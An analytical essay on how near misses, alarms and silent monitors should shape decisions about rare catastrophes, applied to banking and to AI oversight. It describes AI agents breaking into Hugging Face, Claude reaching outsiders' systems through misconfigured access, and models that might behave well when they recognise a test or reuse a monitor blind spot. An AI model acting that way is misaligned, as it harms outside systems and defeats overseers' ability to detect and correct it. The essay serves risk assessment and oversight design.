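In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators were confused at first but stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not heard about the earlier event. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted.

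American regulators now calculate how close such events came to an accident. In an invented example, a valve sticks open, and an accident follows only if the operators also fail to notice in time (a 1 in 10 chance) and the emergency cooling then fails (1 in 100). The event therefore had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident. If plants report ten such events in 1,000 years of operation, then

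expected accidents = 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 in 1,000 years

or one in 100,000 years. With no accidents in the record and no model of the path, the rule of three would show only that accidents are rarer than about one in 333 years. The model extracts far more information from the same record because it adds knowledge about how the plant works.

Aviation provides a similar example. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned only its own pilots. The United States then created a confidential system, run by NASA, for reporting such events across the industry. These reports are useful because the next crew will fly the same route over the same terrain, using the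 same charts.

These calculations can still be badly wrong if one cause disables several safeguards. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup generators at once.

For AI, the path to a catastrophe is uncertain. If the accident is an AI system attacking an outside company, the break-in was the accident itself rather than a near miss. If the accident is a loss of control, the agents would also have had to pursue something beyond a test score, keep running on computers that OpenAI could not switch off, and withstand efforts to remove them. If each of these had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the break-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a loss of control. At 1 in 2 each, the chance would be 1 in 8. Nobody has measured these chances, and they are unlikely to be independent, since a more capable system would be better at all three.

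What stopped the agents also matters. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July, so a safeguard worked as intended, though late. But a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. A deliberate shutdown would be evidence that control still worked, but if the process was unrelated to the attack, the agents might have got considerably further without it.

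Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by combining the two substitutes. They could recreate a real incident in a sealed environment, remove one barrier at a time, and count how often the agents get further. AISI did part of this when it repeated the Mythos 5 incident in simulations. Recreating the Hugging Face break-in would require access to the model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not query that model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

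## What an alarm, or its absence, justifies

A monitor's operators have to decide what to do when it raises an alarm and what to conclude when it doesn't, even when nobody knows how well it would detect a catastrophe. Both decisions start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

### How many alarms are real

If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

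precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

If a country has a banking crisis in one year out of 43, it would have about 10 crisis years and 420 calm ones over 430 years. A model with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would give alarms for 8 of the crisis years and 42 of the calm ones, so 8 of its 50 alarms, or 16%, would be real.

Because calm years are so common, perfect recall would raise the precision only to 19%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 66%.

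The base rate has to cover the same period as the alarm. If an alarm warns of a crisis within three years, the base rate is about 7% and the precision rises to 37.5%, but the authorities may have to keep up their precautions for three years.

Nobody knows the base rate for loss of control of an AI system. An alarm with the same recall (80%) and false-alarm rate (10%) multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the two, 8, whatever the odds were before. Someone who thought the risk was 0.1% should now put it at 0.8%, and someone who thought it was 10% should now put it at 47%, so they may still disagree about what to do.

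### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth acting on

Danielsson and Uthemann object that most alarms from close monitoring of the financial system would be false. That is a good reason not to read an alarm as a prediction, but it can still be right to act on one. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the event is above 10%. If a precaution prevents only part of the loss, only that part counts:

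act if probability × avoidable loss > cost of acting

Suppose a precaution costs 1 for a year, a crisis costs 100, and the precaution averts half of that loss. If an alarm has a precision of 16%, acting on it averts an expected loss of 0.16 × 50 = 8 at a cost of 1, so the country should act even though about five in six alarms are false.

In this example, however, the precaution is worth taking even without a model. At the base rate of 2.3%, it averts an expected loss of 1.16 a year, slightly more than it costs. The model is useful mainly for identifying years when the country can skip the precaution. Of the 380 years without an alarm, only 2 (0.5%) are crisis years, so taking the precaution in years without an alarm would avert an expected loss of just 0.26 a year.

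| Policy over 430 years | Cost of precautions | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act every year | 430 | 500 | 70 |
| Act on the model's alarms | 50 | 400 | 350 |
| Act only in crisis years (perfect forecast) | 10 | 500 | 490 |

The best policy without a model gains 70, and a perfect forecast gains 490. Using the model adds 280 to the gain of 70, which is two thirds of the 420 that a perfect forecast would add. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, this share is highest when the ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate, where it equals the recall minus the false-alarm rate. For this model, that maximum is 70%.

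The model is useful only for precautions that cost between 0.5% and 16% of the avoidable loss. Cheaper ones are worth taking all the time, and more expensive ones aren't worth taking even after an alarm. Richardson uses the same reasoning to examine how much different users benefit from a forecast. A supervisor who can ask banks for extra reports after an alarm may find the model useful, while one whose only option is to close banks may be right to ignore it.

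Alarms are most useful when a small correction is enough. Bialonski and colleagues used their predictions to time small, local interventions in a simulated chain of units, and these interventions suppressed the extreme events completely. A false alarm does little harm when the correction is that small. Few people who must prevent a bank run or stop an AI agent have such a small and reliable remedy.

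### False alarms, trust and irreversible steps

The calculation assumes that people respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first. With a precision of 16%, there is a 42% chance that the first five alarms are all false, and many people would then ignore the sixth.

A stricter alarm threshold can then be better, even though it misses more crises. Suppose a stricter version of the model has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it gives about 14 alarms in 430 years instead of 50. If people always comply, the original version has a net gain of 350 and the stricter one 286. If they comply with 30% of the alarms from the original version and 90% of those from the stricter one, the gains are 105 and 257. These compliance rates are invented, but the people who set a threshold need to estimate the real ones. It may also help to announce the expected precision beforehand, so that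 people expect some false alarms.

Trust is easier to keep in weather forecasting because users can check after a season whether acting on the forecasts helped them, as Palmer and Richardson suggest. But a bank supervisor has a 69% chance of never seeing a correct alarm from the model in the example during a 20-year career. Even a supervisor who follows a good policy will therefore usually look overcautious.

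When a precaution is expensive or hard to undo, it may be better to investigate the alarm first. Suppose the alarm has a 16% chance of being real, and a precaution that costs 5 would avert a loss of 50. Acting immediately has an expected gain of 0.16 × 50 − 5 = 3. If a month's investigation could establish whether the alarm is real, acting only on real alarms would gain 0.16 × (50 − 5) = 7.2. Waiting is better unless more than about 58% of real crises strike within that month.

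The same reasoning favours delay when carrying on is the irreversible choice. For example, a developer who postpones publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can still publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are published.

Pauses in AI development are costly but reversible. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that it had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The pause was a response to an alarm, whereas the slowdown came only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

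### What a silent monitor shows

If a monitor raises no alarm, the remaining risk is

(1 − r)·b / ((1 − r)·b + (1 − f)·(1 − b))

The table starts from a risk of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Recall | Risk if there is no alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 2.2% |

A recall of 55% is the lower confidence limit for a model that detected all five past episodes. At a recall of 10%, the monitor raises an alarm equally often for dangerous and harmless cases, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence either way. Below 10%, the absence of an alarm is slight evidence of danger. This could happen if dangerous AI models recognised a test and behaved well, while harmless ones sometimes set off the alarm by accident.

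Nobody knows which row applies unless someone has measured the recall on real cases. Someone who considers recalls of 90% and 20% equally likely should use the average, 55%, which leaves a risk of 1.0%. That is more than four times the risk left by a monitor known to have a recall of 90%.

The difference can change the decision. In the banking example, the absence of an alarm from a model with 80% recall justified dropping the precaution. With 20% recall, the risk in a year without an alarm would be 2.1%, and the precaution would avert an expected loss of 1.04 at a cost of 1, so the country should keep it every year.

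A search for past incidents can also miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of Claude getting into outsiders' real systems and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. The first search therefore caught three of the four known incidents, and a smaller share of the total if others remain undiscovered.

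Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding four out of four only supports a recall of at least 47%. Even that figure is generous, because Anthropic already knew of the four incidents, and all of them came from tests that one partner had built and misconfigured in the same way. The search would also have missed any incident that left no sign of internet access, because Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts.

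A monitor can also be silent because it isn't working, in which case it misses every event. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse after disclosing that it had initially missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier.

### Why METR accepted that the risk was low

We can judge a system to be low-risk either because it is unable to cause a catastrophe or because it could cause one but nobody has seen it try. Only the second judgment depends on the monitor's recall, which is the share of real attempts it detects.

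In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

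A hypothetical example shows why the reason for the verdict matters. Suppose limited capabilities keep the risk at 0.1%, and that it would otherwise be 2%. A silent monitor with a recall of 20% lowers the 0.1% only to 0.09%, so the limited capabilities account for nearly all of the reduction in risk. If the next model lacks those limits, the risk after the test is 1.8%, 20 times as high, even though the monitor is just as silent.

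Anthropic's argument relies partly on the absence of alarms. Its first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. In effect, this is a claim that recall is high, and several later claims depend on it. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, so monitoring would catch at least one. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it catches at least one of ten 89% of the time. But the chances are not independent if the model has found a blind spot, because it can use that blind spot for all ten attempts.

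METR had raised both issues before. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity, or recall, of the alignment assessment.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their verdict applies to the models of July, and because it rested mainly on those models' limited capabilities, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

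### What to ask of a warning model

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control. A regulator or a developer's own board could still set several conditions for relying on a warning model.

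- The test should hold out whole episodes, in every country that a crisis hit. For AI, all attacks by one group of agents should likewise stay together. The result should include the number of independent episodes as well as the score.
- The model should use only data that people had at the time, before any revisions, and only labels they could have assigned by then.
- A simple baseline should face the same test. The minimum is a comparison with always acting, never acting and a short logistic regression.
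- The developer should avoid the forecaster's dilemma by scoring all periods with a proper score such as the Brier score. But such a score can make a useful warning of a rare event look weak. In the banking example, the model captures two thirds of the possible gain, yet its Brier score is only 11% better than that of someone who always gives the base rate. The user should therefore also see the net gain at their own costs.
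- The developer should state where the model is valid: for which systems, which range of readings and which causes of failure, and until what date. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI earns trust on tasks with plentiful data, and people then use it for rare events to which it is less suited.
- Each alarm level should have a named action and a person responsible for taking it. The developer should also record what was done, so that a prevented failure doesn't later count as a false alarm.

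Indicators can also stop working when models improve. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the danger of AI taking over research and development. Models scored so close to the maximum on most of the autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure further progress. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

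Vague thresholds cause trouble even when the measurements are good. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both findings can be right, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. But if informed people can't agree on whether an alarm has gone off, no action will reliably follow.

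### Precautions that need no warning

A precaution is worth keeping permanently if it costs less than the loss it would avert in periods without an alarm. When nobody knows the monitor's recall, the risk in those periods may be almost as high as the base rate, which strengthens the case for permanent precautions.

In banking, the main example is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under international rules agreed after 2008, authorities can require an extra buffer, normally up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and release it in a downturn. Banks usually get up to a year to meet an increase, so if authorities wait for an alarm before raising the buffer, they need the alarm well over a year before the downturn. Some authorities, including the Bank of England, therefore aim to keep part of the buffer in place in ordinary times.

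The cost comes from funding loans with more shareholders' money and less debt. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and lenders to the bank expect 4%, replacing debt worth 1% of assets with capital costs the bank 0.06% of its assets a year. The bank may pass this cost on to borrowers, or some lending may move to firms the rules don't cover. The cost to society is probably smaller, because a bank with more capital is safer and its investors should accept lower returns, but economists disagree about how much smaller.

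AI developers can limit what a system can do, for example by cutting off internet access or requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. At one minute per action, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check all of an agent's 1,000 daily actions, but only ten minutes to check the irreversible ones if they make up 1% of the total. After months of approving harmless requests, the person may stop reading them carefully, much as people stop responding to alarms after many false ones.

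Limits can fail too. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Unlike a catastrophe detector, such a barrier is easy to test, because engineers can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment as often as they like, and the test needs no examples of past catastrophes.

Staged release limits how many people a failure can harm before the developer finds it. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day and a new model fails badly in one conversation per million. A full release would produce about 300 failures in a month. If only 1% of users get the model for the first month, there would be about three, with a 95% chance of at least one. The drawback is that everyone else waits a month, and a competitor may release its own model in that time.

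Staged release reduces the need for advance warning, but the developer still has to monitor for those first failures. It also works badly for failures that appear only at scale. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial with a handful of them might have looked harmless.
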